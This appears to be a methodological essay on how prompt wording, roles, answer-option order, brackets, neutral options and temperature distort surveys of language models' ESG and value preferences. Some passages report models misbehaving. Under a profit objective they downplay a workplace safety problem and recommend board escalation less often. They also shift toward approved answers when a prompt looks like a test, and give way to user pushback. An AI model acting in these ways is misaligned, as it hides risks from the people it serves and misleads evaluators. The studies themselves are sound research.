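On questions about opinions and values, the average score was 0.933 when Kamal and colleagues swapped words for near-synonyms, 0.917 when they added spelling mistakes, and 0.888 when they paraphrased the instruction. On factual questions, the score was 0.938 for all three changes. Answers about opinions were therefore somewhat more sensitive to paraphrase than answers about facts, although reordering the answer options lowered both scores far more. The score treats all changes of answer alike, so a move from zero sacrifice to more than 50 basis points would count the same as a move to the next option.

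Stable answers alone don't show that a survey is valid, since Claude Haiku 4.5's votes on water quality never changed even when the price did. A good test also includes a change that ought to alter the answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with 50 medical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Chandak and colleagues reworded the sentences describing the values at stake, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. In another version, they reversed the values themselves.

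Across three frontier models, running the same case again changed 3% of the decisions. Rewording changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the values changed 23%. Rewording therefore added less than 6 percentage points to the models' ordinary inconsistency, while reversing the values added 20. Most decisions stayed the same after the reversal, perhaps because other facts in the case supported the same decision.

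The evidence closest to investing comes from Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*. They asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, what share of a household's financial assets should be in stocks. The 800 household profiles came from a US survey that had asked the same people twice, two years apart, how much financial risk they would take. Each model was given each household's profile once with the first answer and once with the second, with everything else unchanged. When the two answers differed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When a model was given the same prompt twice, the share moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

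Bakshi and colleagues then rewrote the prompt in three ways for 100 of the households. One version told the model to act in the client's best interest, another had the client speak in the first person, and the third asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. With the original prompt, a household's two recommendations differed by 11.8 to 18.2 points on average. The rewritten prompts changed that difference by −1.4 to +2.5 points.

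This shows that wording had little effect on how strongly the advice responded to the client's attitude to risk, but wording could still have had a large effect on the advice itself. If the instruction about the client's best interest had lowered every recommendation by ten points, the difference between the two recommendations would have stayed the same. A survey of trade-offs is concerned with the level of the answers, so a researcher would have to compare the answers themselves across wordings.

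The effect of wording on a trade-off rate seems to depend on the model. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated willingness to pay for extras such as a view or club access from models' choices, then repeated this with paraphrased scenarios. The original estimates were mostly typical of those from the paraphrased scenarios. But Llama 3.3 70B's estimates varied widely, and for some extras they included negative amounts, meaning the model would pay to avoid the extra.

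Researchers disagree about whether asking a model to reason before answering changes its answers much. Tjuatja and colleagues found that it changed their models' behaviour very little. Libovický, who used the World Values Survey in three languages, found that it significantly affected how closely models appeared to match people. A request for reasoning adds no facts about the question, so a researcher who wants to describe a model's default answer should test prompts with and without one.

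A model can also pass a paraphrase test because it was trained to. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reworded each of a set of US survey questions in 25 ways and trained small open models on the reworded versions, with answers typical of either Democrats or Republicans. They then asked the questions in their original wording, which they had kept out of the training. Among Llama 3.1 8B's answers that matched only one party's majority, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mix of answers in training. The training therefore carried over to new wordings of the same question. On questions with no counterpart in the training data, the lean was still present but weaker. To test whether a model leans towards ES performance in general, researchers should therefore ask about different companies and kinds of improvement,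 as well as rewording one question.

### Assigning a role

An assigned role should affect the answer, because fund managers and private savers have different duties and information. Li and Yu report that the GPT models' pro-ESG preferences were even stronger without the role prompts.

That is true of the ranking of what drives a company's value, where ES performance rose from an average rank of 4.53 to 3.60 (1 is the most important of six). On the trade-off question, however, the published share of answers that accept a sacrifice fell from 53% to 49%. The remaining answers moved to the option that there is no trade-off.

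Even the direction of this small change is uncertain. Li and Yu's note to the comparison lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the published averages with the assigned role match their results for individual models only if GPT-5 is included. The middle column below leaves GPT-5 out.

| | With role, as published | With role, excluding GPT-5 | Without role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of ES performance (1 to 6) | 4.53 | 4.36 | 3.60 |
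| Average materiality of ES issues (0 to 4) | 2.75 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| Good ES performers (−2 to +2) | +1.27 | +1.33 | +1.48 |
| Would accept a loss of 1–10 basis points | 53% | 41% | 49% |
| No trade-off | 47% | 59% | 51% |
| ESG portfolio minus market (percentage points) | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.16 |
| Invest in ESG because it is the right thing to do | 59% | 50% | 56% |

If the answers without a role come from the four listed models, removing the role raised willingness to accept a loss by 8 percentage points. If they also include GPT-5, removing the role lowered it by 4. The ethical reason for investing likewise either rose by 6 points or fell by 3, depending on which models are included. The other measures moved in favour of ESG either way, although the change in materiality could be as small as 0.06. Li and Yu's remark therefore holds for the models' beliefs about companies and returns, but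 is unproven for what the models would give up.

The role prompt sets a date as well as an occupation, so removing it could change the answers for either reason. The questions also assume a role, since they refer to companies in "your investment universe". Without the role prompt, it is unclear whose investments these are, and different models may interpret the phrase differently.

Many real managers chose zero sacrifice because of their duty to clients, but no GPT model did, with or without the role prompt. The role prompt may not have conveyed that duty. Stating the duty in the prompt would test this better than giving only a job title.

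Li and Yu justify their role prompts partly by citing *AI and Perception Biases in Investments* (Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues, 2025), which compared a model's answers with those of the people it was meant to imitate. Fedyk and colleagues asked 1,272 Americans to rate stocks, bonds and cash from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and asked GPT-4 the same questions. When given no demographic details, GPT-4 rated stocks 4.6 on average, while the people rated them 3.8. In 83% of the runs, its ratings were closest to those of young people with high incomes, who made up less than 30% of the population.

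Fedyk and colleagues then assigned GPT-4 a gender, an age above or below about 39, and an income above or below $54,000. This produced eight groups, each with an average rating for stocks, bonds and cash. The correlation between GPT-4's 24 averages and those from people was 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match in pattern). Some of this agreement arises because both GPT-4 and people rated stocks above cash. But the correlations across the eight groups were also high for stocks alone (0.78) and cash alone (0.77), though lower for bonds (0.58). GPT-4 rated bonds higher as a woman than as a man, the reverse of the difference among people.

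These results indicate that leaving demographics out of a prompt doesn't produce a neutral respondent. The default prompt told GPT-4 to imagine being an online survey participant, which might suggest someone young. But when Fedyk and colleagues removed the word "online", 79% of the answers still resembled those of young high earners, so the word explains little of the lean toward that group. A role can improve a simulation, but the success of specifying age, gender and income with GPT-4 doesn't mean that assigning the job of fund manager will work with other models.

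Fedyk and colleagues also tried to find out why GPT-4 favoured stocks. They gave it invented examples that reversed the usual ratings, so that young high earners tended to dislike stocks. With 20 such examples in the prompt, more than half of the answers resembled those of older people with low incomes. They infer that GPT-4 had been imitating a young high earner and had no preference for stocks of its own. But the usual ratings were mostly favourable, so reversing them also filled the prompt with unfavourable ones, which GPT-4 may have copied.

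The effect of a role can also depend on whether a researcher measures the model's written answers or the probabilities it gives to the options. Shen and colleagues told models they came from a particular country and compared their answers with those of people there. The match improved for nearly every model, but for several, including Llama 3.1 70B, it improved much less in the written answers than in the probabilities. A role may therefore change the probabilities even when it seems to have no effect on the written answers.

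### Telling the model what to aim for

Companies often give a model an objective as well as a role. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested a common example. Eight models, all older ones such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, worked as a financial assistant for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each read a document about a possible safety problem. In one document, workplace accidents had doubled twice in three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator wrote that they were still below the level that required telling the board. The model then rated the problem's severity and said whether the board should hear about it.

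Some prompts included an extra paragraph that made maximizing the company's profitability the primary objective. It also said that the company would judge the model on whether it caught serious issues without escalating routine ones. With this paragraph, the share of responses that recommended going to the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The share that accepted the reassurance and did nothing further rose by 6.8 percentage points.

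So's second experiment, on four of the models, left out the wording about sorting issues because the original paragraph contained more than a profit objective. The profit objective alone still raised the share of dismissive responses by 8.3 points. Telling the model to maximize growth or efficiency raised it by 9.7 points, while an objective that mentioned only safety changed it by 0.6 points. The effect of the original paragraph was 20.7 points for o4-mini but close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. In a small follow-up with ten trials per condition, o4-mini's shift fell to about 3 points when it reasoned at greater length.

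So argues that this is an alignment failure and not obedience, because models that were just following instructions would have responded to the safety objective too. That inference is open to doubt because every prompt, including the one without an objective, already contained a company policy of telling the board about worrying safety trends, so adding a safety objective may have made little difference.

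The models rated the same problems as less severe when they had a profit objective. This matters more for a survey's validity than a change in their recommendations, because the objective might justify a different recommendation but does not make an accident any less serious. Without the objective, only 0.3% of responses rated severity as "low", but that rating appeared under both versions of the profit paragraph that So tested. So acknowledges that the models could have understood severity as the effect on the business, which would make the change more reasonable.

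The same distinction applies to ESG questions. If a bank tells a model to maximize profits, that instruction justifies a smaller sacrifice for ES performance, but not a different forecast of whether companies that do well on ES will outperform. If the forecast changes too, the model's stated beliefs partly reflect its instructions, and a researcher cannot use them to explain its preferences.

Relevant information can also have unwanted effects. When Bakshi and colleagues told models that people's answers about risk are unreliable, which is true, some models relied less on the client's answer and more on the client's age. Clients unwilling to take any risk then received advice to hold 22% of their assets in stocks instead of 4%. Some change in the advice was reasonable, but those clients might well object to its size.

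### Answers that sound good

People sometimes answer surveys in the way they think others will approve of, for example by overstating how much they give to charity. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found a similar bias in language models. They gave models questions from a personality test and varied how many the model saw at once. When models saw more questions, which made the test easier to recognise, their answers shifted towards traits that people approve of. The study tested 2024 models on personality, so we can't use it to estimate how large the bias is when a current model answers questions about ESG.

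A bias toward approved answers when a prompt looks like a test could plausibly explain some of Li and Yu's results. Every GPT answer expressed high concern about climate change, with or without the assigned role. But a model that had learned to express concern from its training text would give the same answers even if nothing in the prompt looked like a test. Rewording the question can't separate these explanations, because every version makes the approved answer equally obvious.

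Following Salecha and colleagues' method, a researcher could ask the trade-off question alone in one session and at the end of a full ESG questionnaire in another. If the model accepts a larger sacrifice in the second session, the earlier questions have influenced its answer. The model may detect that its values are being tested, or it may keep its answer consistent with what it has just said about the importance of ES performance. Asking the trade-off question after a long questionnaire on an unrelated topic, such as office software, would help to distinguish these explanations.

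The answer people would approve of may depend on the role a model is assigned. They may approve of a private saver who puts the environment first, but expect a fund manager to refuse to give up a client's money. A role prompt could therefore reverse the direction of a bias toward approved answers, and a model that answered differently in the two roles might be giving the answer each audience would approve of.

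### Three versions of the return question

A researcher could separate the effect of wording from the effect of a legal duty with three versions of the question, each followed by the same five options as in the original survey:

- Version A: "How much long-term return a year, if any, would you accept a company giving up to improve its environmental and social performance?"
- Version B: "A company is considering ways to improve its environmental and social performance. What yearly reduction in long-term return, if any, would be acceptable to you?"
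- Version C: "You invest for a pension fund, and the law requires you to put its members' financial interests first. How much long-term return a year, if any, would you accept a company giving up to improve its environmental and social performance?"

Wordings A and B ask for the same thing, so a difference between their answers suggests the question is unreliable. The researcher should first run A twice to see how much the answers vary on their own. If "zero" makes up 5% of the answers to A in both runs but 40% of the answers to B, the wording has changed the result.

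A and C differ only in C's first sentence, so a difference between their answers shows the effect of adding the pension fund and the duty. If the share of "zero" answers rises from 5% in A to 60% in C, the model has responded to a relevant fact, and its answer to A is a poor guide to how it would advise a pension fund. If the answers don't differ, the result would be as hard to interpret as the missing zeros in Li and Yu's results, and the model might also have assumed such a duty in A. Asking the model to explain its answer might help.

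B and C differ in both wording and duty, so either or both could explain a difference between them. Comparing them is still a useful check on wording, because if wording doesn't matter, the gap between B and C should be about as large as the gap between A and C. Suppose "zero" makes up 5% of answers for A, 40% for B and 60% for C. The duty then appears to add 55 percentage points measured from A but only 20 measured from B. The researcher could say that the duty makes the model more cautious, but not by how much.

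## How do the answer options change the result?

The answer options are part of the prompt, so a model's choice can depend on their order, labels, number and amounts even when the question stays the same. Li and Yu report results for only one set of amounts in the trade-off question.

### Position and letter

A model can favour an option because it comes first or because its label is the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, looked for this in 43 models, the newest of which were GPT-4 and Llama 3. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. They put each question's answers in many different orders, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and calculated each model's "A-bias":

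$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

Here $P(\text{A})$ is the probability of choosing A, averaged over the answer orders, and $k$ is the number of options. Every answer appears under A equally often, so a model that responded only to the content would score zero. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and many of the smaller ones chose A almost every time.

Averaging over the answer orders cancels this bias. After averaging, the answers of base models, which have had no post-training, were close to an even split on every question. For example, Americans divide about equally between men and women, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The base models split about evenly on both questions. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but were still closer to an even split than to the US population's answers. Even GPT-4,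 whose answers came closest to the US population's, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The same thing happened with opinions. Earlier researchers had concluded that base models best represented people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers are closest to an even split, so a model that answered at random would also seem to agree with them most. Randomising the order of the answer options removed the differences between models that had appeared with a fixed order.

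Suppose a model picks option A 80% of the time, regardless of what option A is. If A is "zero sacrifice" and B is "some sacrifice", the model appears to reject a sacrifice 80% of the time. Swapping the options makes it appear to accept one 80% of the time, and averaging the two orders gives 50%. That average doesn't mean the model is undecided between the two, so researchers should publish the results for each order as well as the average.

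Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also shuffled the letters separately from the positions. Letters had a more widespread effect than positions, especially in small models. The researchers suspected that A stands out because so many English sentences begin with it, and when they replaced the label B with I, small models favoured I. Using letters that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter bias somewhat but increased the bias towards particular positions.

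The favoured position also differs between models. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* reports order effects in opposite directions for different versions of Llama 2. On questions with five options, *SCOPE* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini and Llama models favoured the first, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the fourth or last. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing a response scale shifted average answers towards the options listed later. The shift was about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of the 0.25 gap between neighbouring options on a five-point scale.

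Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options often changed the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

Order doesn't distort every model's answers this much. Kunkel and colleagues excluded only three models from their survey of environmental attitudes for this reason. But Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found large order effects in three small open models, and no single order worked best for all of them. According to *GYROval*, neither asking a model to reason first nor telling it that the options are in random order removes the bias. For models that return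 only text, the only remedy left is to vary the order and average the answers.

If the models Li and Yu tested saw the options in the order the paper lists them, "zero" came first and "no trade-off" came last. In that case, a preference for the first option or for the letter A can't explain why no model ever chose "zero". A preference for late options could have led models to choose "no trade-off" more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned towards late options in *SCOPE*, chose "no trade-off" in 67 of 100 runs. Reversing the list would show whether position contributed to that result.

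### Numeric brackets

Brackets also suggest what a normal answer is. Li and Yu's highest bracket starts just above 50 basis points, which makes 50 look like a large sacrifice, but it would look modest if the highest bracket started above 500. Survey researchers have long known that the design of a scale can bias people's answers, and the brackets in a prompt could bias a model's answers in the same way. The size of this effect is uncertain, and it can't be measured with a single set of brackets.

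The widths of the brackets also affect the result. The 1-to-10 bracket covers ten whole-number amounts and the 11-to-50 bracket covers forty. The midpoint rises from 5.5 basis points in the first bracket to 30.5 in the second, so a model that moves one place down the list because of a position bias appears to accept a sacrifice more than five times as large. Two models in adjacent brackets might also be almost identical, with one accepting a sacrifice of 10 basis points and the other 11.

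A bracket's amount and its place in the list change together. The five models that almost always chose 1 to 10 basis points may have chosen that bracket for its amount, or because it was the smallest answer that still supports ES performance. Both explanations predict the same choice with Li and Yu's brackets.

### Neutral answers

A forced choice offers no neutral answer, no "it depends" and no way to abstain. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used forced choices and reported that GPT-4o valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. Khan and colleagues suspected that this result depended on the missing neutral option. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries on two scales. The four-point scale ran from strongly preferring to save a person from one country to strongly preferring to save a person from the other, and the five-point scale added "no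 preference" in the middle.

With the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. With the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers are largely constructed in response to the format and don't reveal stable preferences. (They averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility curves, so this was not an exact replication.)

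The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. GPT-4o might have a weak preference that appears only when it can't decline to choose, or it might have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer about human lives. Which format is more informative depends on how the model will be used. A model that has to put one of two funds into a portfolio can't answer "no preference", while a model advising a client can say that the choice depends on the client's goals.

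In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much neutral options change the apparent match between what models say they value and what they choose. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they showed each model two values and asked which should take priority. They asked about every pair in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. To measure revealed preferences, they had each model choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other.

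Each model ended up with two rankings of the 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues compared them with Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks and $n$ is 16. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

When the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends", it often did. The share of neutral answers to the stated questions ranged from 48.2% to 100%, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, some models, such as Llama 4, mostly kept choosing an action, while the 8-billion-parameter versions of Mistral 3 were neutral almost every time. The correlation changed as follows:

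| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 means that the root-mean-square difference between a value's two ranks fell from about 5.8 places to 3.6.

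Part of this pattern arises because Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before making the rankings. When a model has to choose between two values it treats as equal, something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, may decide its answer. A ranking built from forced choices counts that answer as much as a firm one. Allowing neutral answers and then dropping them removes these weak comparisons, so the stated ranking contains less noise and matches the other ranking better.

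Dropping neutral answers can remove nearly all the data. If a model is neutral in 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 remain for ranking 16 values. Those 60 may also be unusual cases in which one action is plainly worse, which would make the choices weak evidence of the model's general priorities. The resulting ranking is mostly noise. By chance, the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items is typically about 0.26 above or below zero, so a slightly negative correlation doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values.

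Mahajan and colleagues explain that keeping the neutral answers would create many ties and make the rankings unusable for this comparison. They recommend that future studies model neutrality explicitly. One way would be to count a neutral answer as half a win for each side, as chess ratings do with draws. A model that was always neutral would then have 16 tied values, which accurately describes its answers.

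The correlation of 0.7 applies only to a ranking built from comparisons in which the model picked one of the two values. Every model picked neither in at least 48% of comparisons. The prompts always listed the neutral options as C and D but swapped the order of the two values. Some of the differences in how often models chose the neutral options could therefore reflect a bias toward later options or those letters.

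The answer format also affected whether more capable models appeared to act more consistently with the values they state. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the correlation between capability and how well a model's rankings matched was 0.58 when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers such as "it depends". When all questions forced a choice, the correlation was −0.2 and not statistically significant.

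Li and Yu's question has no neutral answer, since "no trade-off" is itself a belief. None of the options lets a model answer that the acceptable sacrifice depends on the size of the improvement, although many investors would consider that a sensible reply.

### The number of options

A longer scale can record finer differences if the model can use it. *Measuring the Machine* reports that ten-point scales gave noisy, unstable distributions that failed basic validity checks, so the thesis merged the ten points into a positive and a negative category. Merging would not work for a trade-off rate, because it would record whether a model accepts a sacrifice but not how large a sacrifice it accepts. The noisy results may also not hold for current models. Although the thesis dates from 2026, the tests took place in 2022 on LaMDA and PaLM, two Google models that are no longer in use.

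Merging may also introduce a new distortion. Merzlyakova and colleagues turned 158 opinion questions about gender into statements and asked models to rate their agreement on scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 or 10 points. Results from the two-point scale differed substantially from those of all the others. The models also used the midpoint less than people do. In a separate test with ambiguous stories about a man and a woman, the ratings were often at opposite extremes and averaged near zero, so the average alone would make strong, conflicting answers look neutral.

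Khan and colleagues had models use 4-, 5- and 6-point scales to rate pairs of job applicants' cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values. The choice of scale significantly affected the models' apparent preference on five of six cultural dimensions. But only the 5-point scale had a neutral option, and the labels also differed between scales, so the effect may not be due to the number of points alone.

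Removing an option can change how a model divides its answers among the rest. Under the softmax formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options is

$$\frac{P(i \mid x,\tau)}{P(j \mid x,\tau)} = \exp\left(\frac{u_i(x)-u_j(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

If the scores $u_i$ and $u_j$ stay the same, this ratio doesn't depend on the other options. But the list of options is part of the prompt $x$, so deleting one can change all the scores. *Measuring the Machine* gives the example of a question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%, a ratio of 12 to 1. Without that option, the probabilities might become 75% and 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1, even though the deleted option had very little probability.

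To find out how a model would answer without the "no trade-off" option, a researcher has to remove the option and ask again. Dropping the "no trade-off" answers and recalculating the other percentages assumes that the ratios between the remaining answers would be the same without the option.

### Token probabilities and written answers

Some researchers use the probabilities of the model's possible first tokens instead of having it write an answer. They keep the probabilities for the option letters (A, B, C and so on) and rescale them to add up to 100%. This gives a full distribution over the options from a single prompt, but it can be misleading when the model was unlikely to start with one of these letters. Suppose the first token is "I" with a probability of 90%, as in "I would need to know more", A with 2% and B with 1%. Discarding "I" and rescaling gives 67% for A and 33% for B, so the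 result leaves out the model's most likely reply.

Reading a model's answer from its first-token probabilities can be unreliable in practice. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues questioned OpenAI's chat models, they could see only the five most likely first tokens. For most questions, none of the five was an answer letter until they told the model to respond with a single letter. They also cite a 2024 paper, *"My Answer Is C"*, which found that first-token probabilities don't match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. When a model reasons before answering, the first token usually begins the reasoning, so its probability is even weaker evidence of the final choice.

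Scoring whole phrases instead of letters lets the wording of the options affect the result. PaLM favoured "very important" on many questions and gave almost no probability to phrases containing "rather", whatever the question was about. *Measuring the Machine* corrects for this by estimating how much the model favours each phrase in general and replacing that with how often people choose it. On the importance of religion, the correction roughly halved the probability of "very important". But it puts human survey data into the model's results, so some of the agreement between the corrected results and people's answers comes from the correction itself.

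Written answers are closer to what a user would receive, but their format also affects the result. Khan and colleagues found that asking for an option's full text instead of its number often changed answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In Merzlyakova and colleagues' test with stories about a man and a woman, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models when it chose from a list and the least biased when it answered freely. One reason is that free answers let models avoid committing to a choice. Another model sorted the free answers and labelled refusals, expressions of uncertainty and some off-topic replies "unknown", so some of the apparent fall in bias could come from the sorting.

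The answer format still changes results for the strongest models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked frontier models, including Claude Opus 5, for a moral judgement, pushed back, and asked again. The second answer was either free text ending in a fixed line, a yes or no, or a lettered choice. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the models ranked similarly across the three formats by how much they gave way (average rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.93). When the user just challenged the answer, the correlations were 0.30 to 0.63. A format that works for one kind of question may fail for another, so a researcher needs to test the format on the investor question itself.

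### A proposed test of the basis-point question

The following design is a proposed test, and the results in it are predictions, not findings. As in the two-question design suggested earlier, it first asks whether there is a trade-off at all, but it does so in two opposite versions:

- "Does improving a company's environmental and social performance usually reduce its long-term return to shareholders?"
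- "Does improving a company's environmental and social performance usually leave its long-term return to shareholders the same or higher?"

A consistent respondent answers yes to exactly one of these two versions. Both are needed because current models can still lean strongly towards yes or no regardless of content, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Huang and Zhang measure this lean by adding the two shares of yes answers and subtracting 1. If a model says yes to the first version 70% of the time and to the second 60%, the lean towards yes is 0.30. Averaging the 70% of yes answers to the first version with the 40% of no answers to the second gives 55% as the share of answers that indicate belief in a trade-off.

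The researcher next asks every model to assume a cost: "A company can halve its workplace accidents, but this will reduce its long-term return. What is the largest yearly reduction you would accept?" The researcher asks this in separate sessions with three sets of answer brackets, each in all 24 possible orders. The original set uses Li and Yu's amounts, the wider set is 0, 1–50, 51–100 and over 100 basis points, and the finer set is 0, 1–2, 3–10 and over 10 basis points.

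| How the model chooses | Original brackets | Wider brackets | Finer brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts up to 8 basis points | 1–10 | 1–50 | 3–10 |
| Accepts up to 30 basis points | 11–50 | 1–50 | Over 10 |
| Accepts up to 70 basis points | Over 50 | 51–100 | Over 10 |
| Always picks the mildest positive option | 1–10 | 1–50 | 1–2 |
| Always picks the middle positive option | 11–50 | 51–100 | 3–10 |

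Claude 3 Haiku always chose 11–50 basis points in Li and Yu's survey. If that answer reflected a real quantity, the model should choose 1–50 when offered wider brackets. If it chose 51–100 instead, the two answers would contradict each other, and the more likely explanation would be that it prefers a moderate-looking option.

GPT-5 almost always chose 1 to 10 basis points, which could reflect a real limit of, say, 8 basis points or a preference for the mildest positive option. The wider brackets can't distinguish these explanations, because both lead to 1–50. The finer brackets can, because a limit of 8 leads to 3–10 and a preference for the mildest option leads to 1–2. A choice of 1–2 would also be compatible with a real but tiny limit, however. In that case, the model would accept a loss of at most $2,000 a year on a $10 million investment, and "1 to 10 basis points" would have overstated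 the loss it would accept.

When a model's answers vary, the same logic applies to the percentages. The share of answers in the wider 1–50 bracket should equal the combined share in the original 1–10 and 11–50 brackets, apart from random variation. If 90% of answers fall in the two original brackets but only 50% fall in the wider one, the change in brackets has affected the answers.

The researcher should also run each set with "it depends" as an extra option, varying its position in the list like the others. If a model picks it in 60 of 100 runs, the report should give that figure alongside the amounts from the other 40. Publishing only the 40 would repeat the problem with dropped neutral answers, since runs where the model names an amount may not represent the rest.

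## What does asking the same question many times establish?

A model's answer can change between runs, so researchers ask the same question repeatedly and report percentages, as Li and Yu did with 100 runs per model. The percentages estimate the probability of each answer for one model, one prompt and one set of sampling settings. More runs make that estimate more precise but add no information about other wordings, answer options or models.

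In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) posed 20 business dilemmas to two older models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 50 times each at temperature 1. In one dilemma, contamination in a food product is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing or stop to find the source. Each model chose the option that put values such as safety or honesty first in all of its 1,000 runs. Park then added context about shareholders' returns, a financial crisis or pressure from competitors. GPT-5 mini's majority answer flipped in 15 of the 60 combinations of dilemma and context, and Haiku's in only one. Repeating the original dilemmas had not revealed this difference between the models.

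### What temperature 0 hides

A low temperature can make a nearly undecided model look certain. Suppose a model that answers with a single token chooses "1 to 10 basis points" 60% of the time at temperature 1 and "no trade-off" the other 40%. By the softmax formula, it will choose "1 to 10 basis points" 98% of the time at temperature 0.1 and almost always at temperatures near 0. A model that chose "1 to 10 basis points" 99% of the time at temperature 1 would give the same answers near 0, so asking 100 times at that setting provides little more information than asking once.

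At temperature 0, repeated answers contain little noise to average out, and they don't show how close the second choice was. Li and Yu nevertheless call their 100 responses independent and write that averaging them filters out noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing models, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. In one of its examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges evenly from one third to 1 across questions. The model's expected score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, because temperature 0 turns every probability into 0 or 1. Similarly, twelve models that each leaned 55 to 45 towards a small sacrifice would look unanimous at temperature 0.

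Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. GPT-4.1 accepted a sacrifice in 32 of Li and Yu's 100 runs and chose "no trade-off" in the other 68. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) attributes such variation in hosted models to servers that process requests in batches and to designs that route tokens through different parts of the network. These effects change token scores only slightly, so they probably alter an answer only when two tokens are nearly tied at some point in the response. The 32% is a poor measure of how strongly GPT-4.1 favours a sacrifice because it depends partly on how OpenAI's servers handled the requests.

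GPT-5's result is also hard to interpret because it is unclear which temperature Li and Yu used. According to an error message quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the model accepts only temperature 1. If they used that setting, GPT-5's 99 matching answers out of 100 are much stronger evidence than the other models' matching answers at temperature 0. But they may have used a chat version of GPT-5 that accepts other temperatures.

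Many newer models don't allow temperature 0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra always reasons before answering. So do GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which reject requests to turn reasoning off, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A script that asks Claude 5 Sonnet for temperature 0 would therefore run without an error, and a researcher could report a setting that never applied.

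OpenAI's reasoning models also no longer return token probabilities, which *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found could replace repetition. In a simulated market for nappies, the probabilities gave nearly the same average as 1,000 repeated choices at temperature 1, with much less noise. For models that return only text, repetition is the only way to estimate how often each answer occurs.

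### How much the setting matters in practice

Several studies found that temperature had little effect on averages. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the mean and spread of simulated survey answers barely changed across three temperatures, although individual simulated respondents' answers changed more. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that higher settings mostly affected the format and length of replies and left the ratings largely stable.

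Other results were less stable. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports that, for each of several survey questions, the answers collapsed onto a single option at low temperatures. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), one answer per prompt at temperature 0 gave estimates about six points higher than 20 answers per prompt at temperature 1. Both the temperature and the number of answers changed, so either could explain the difference.

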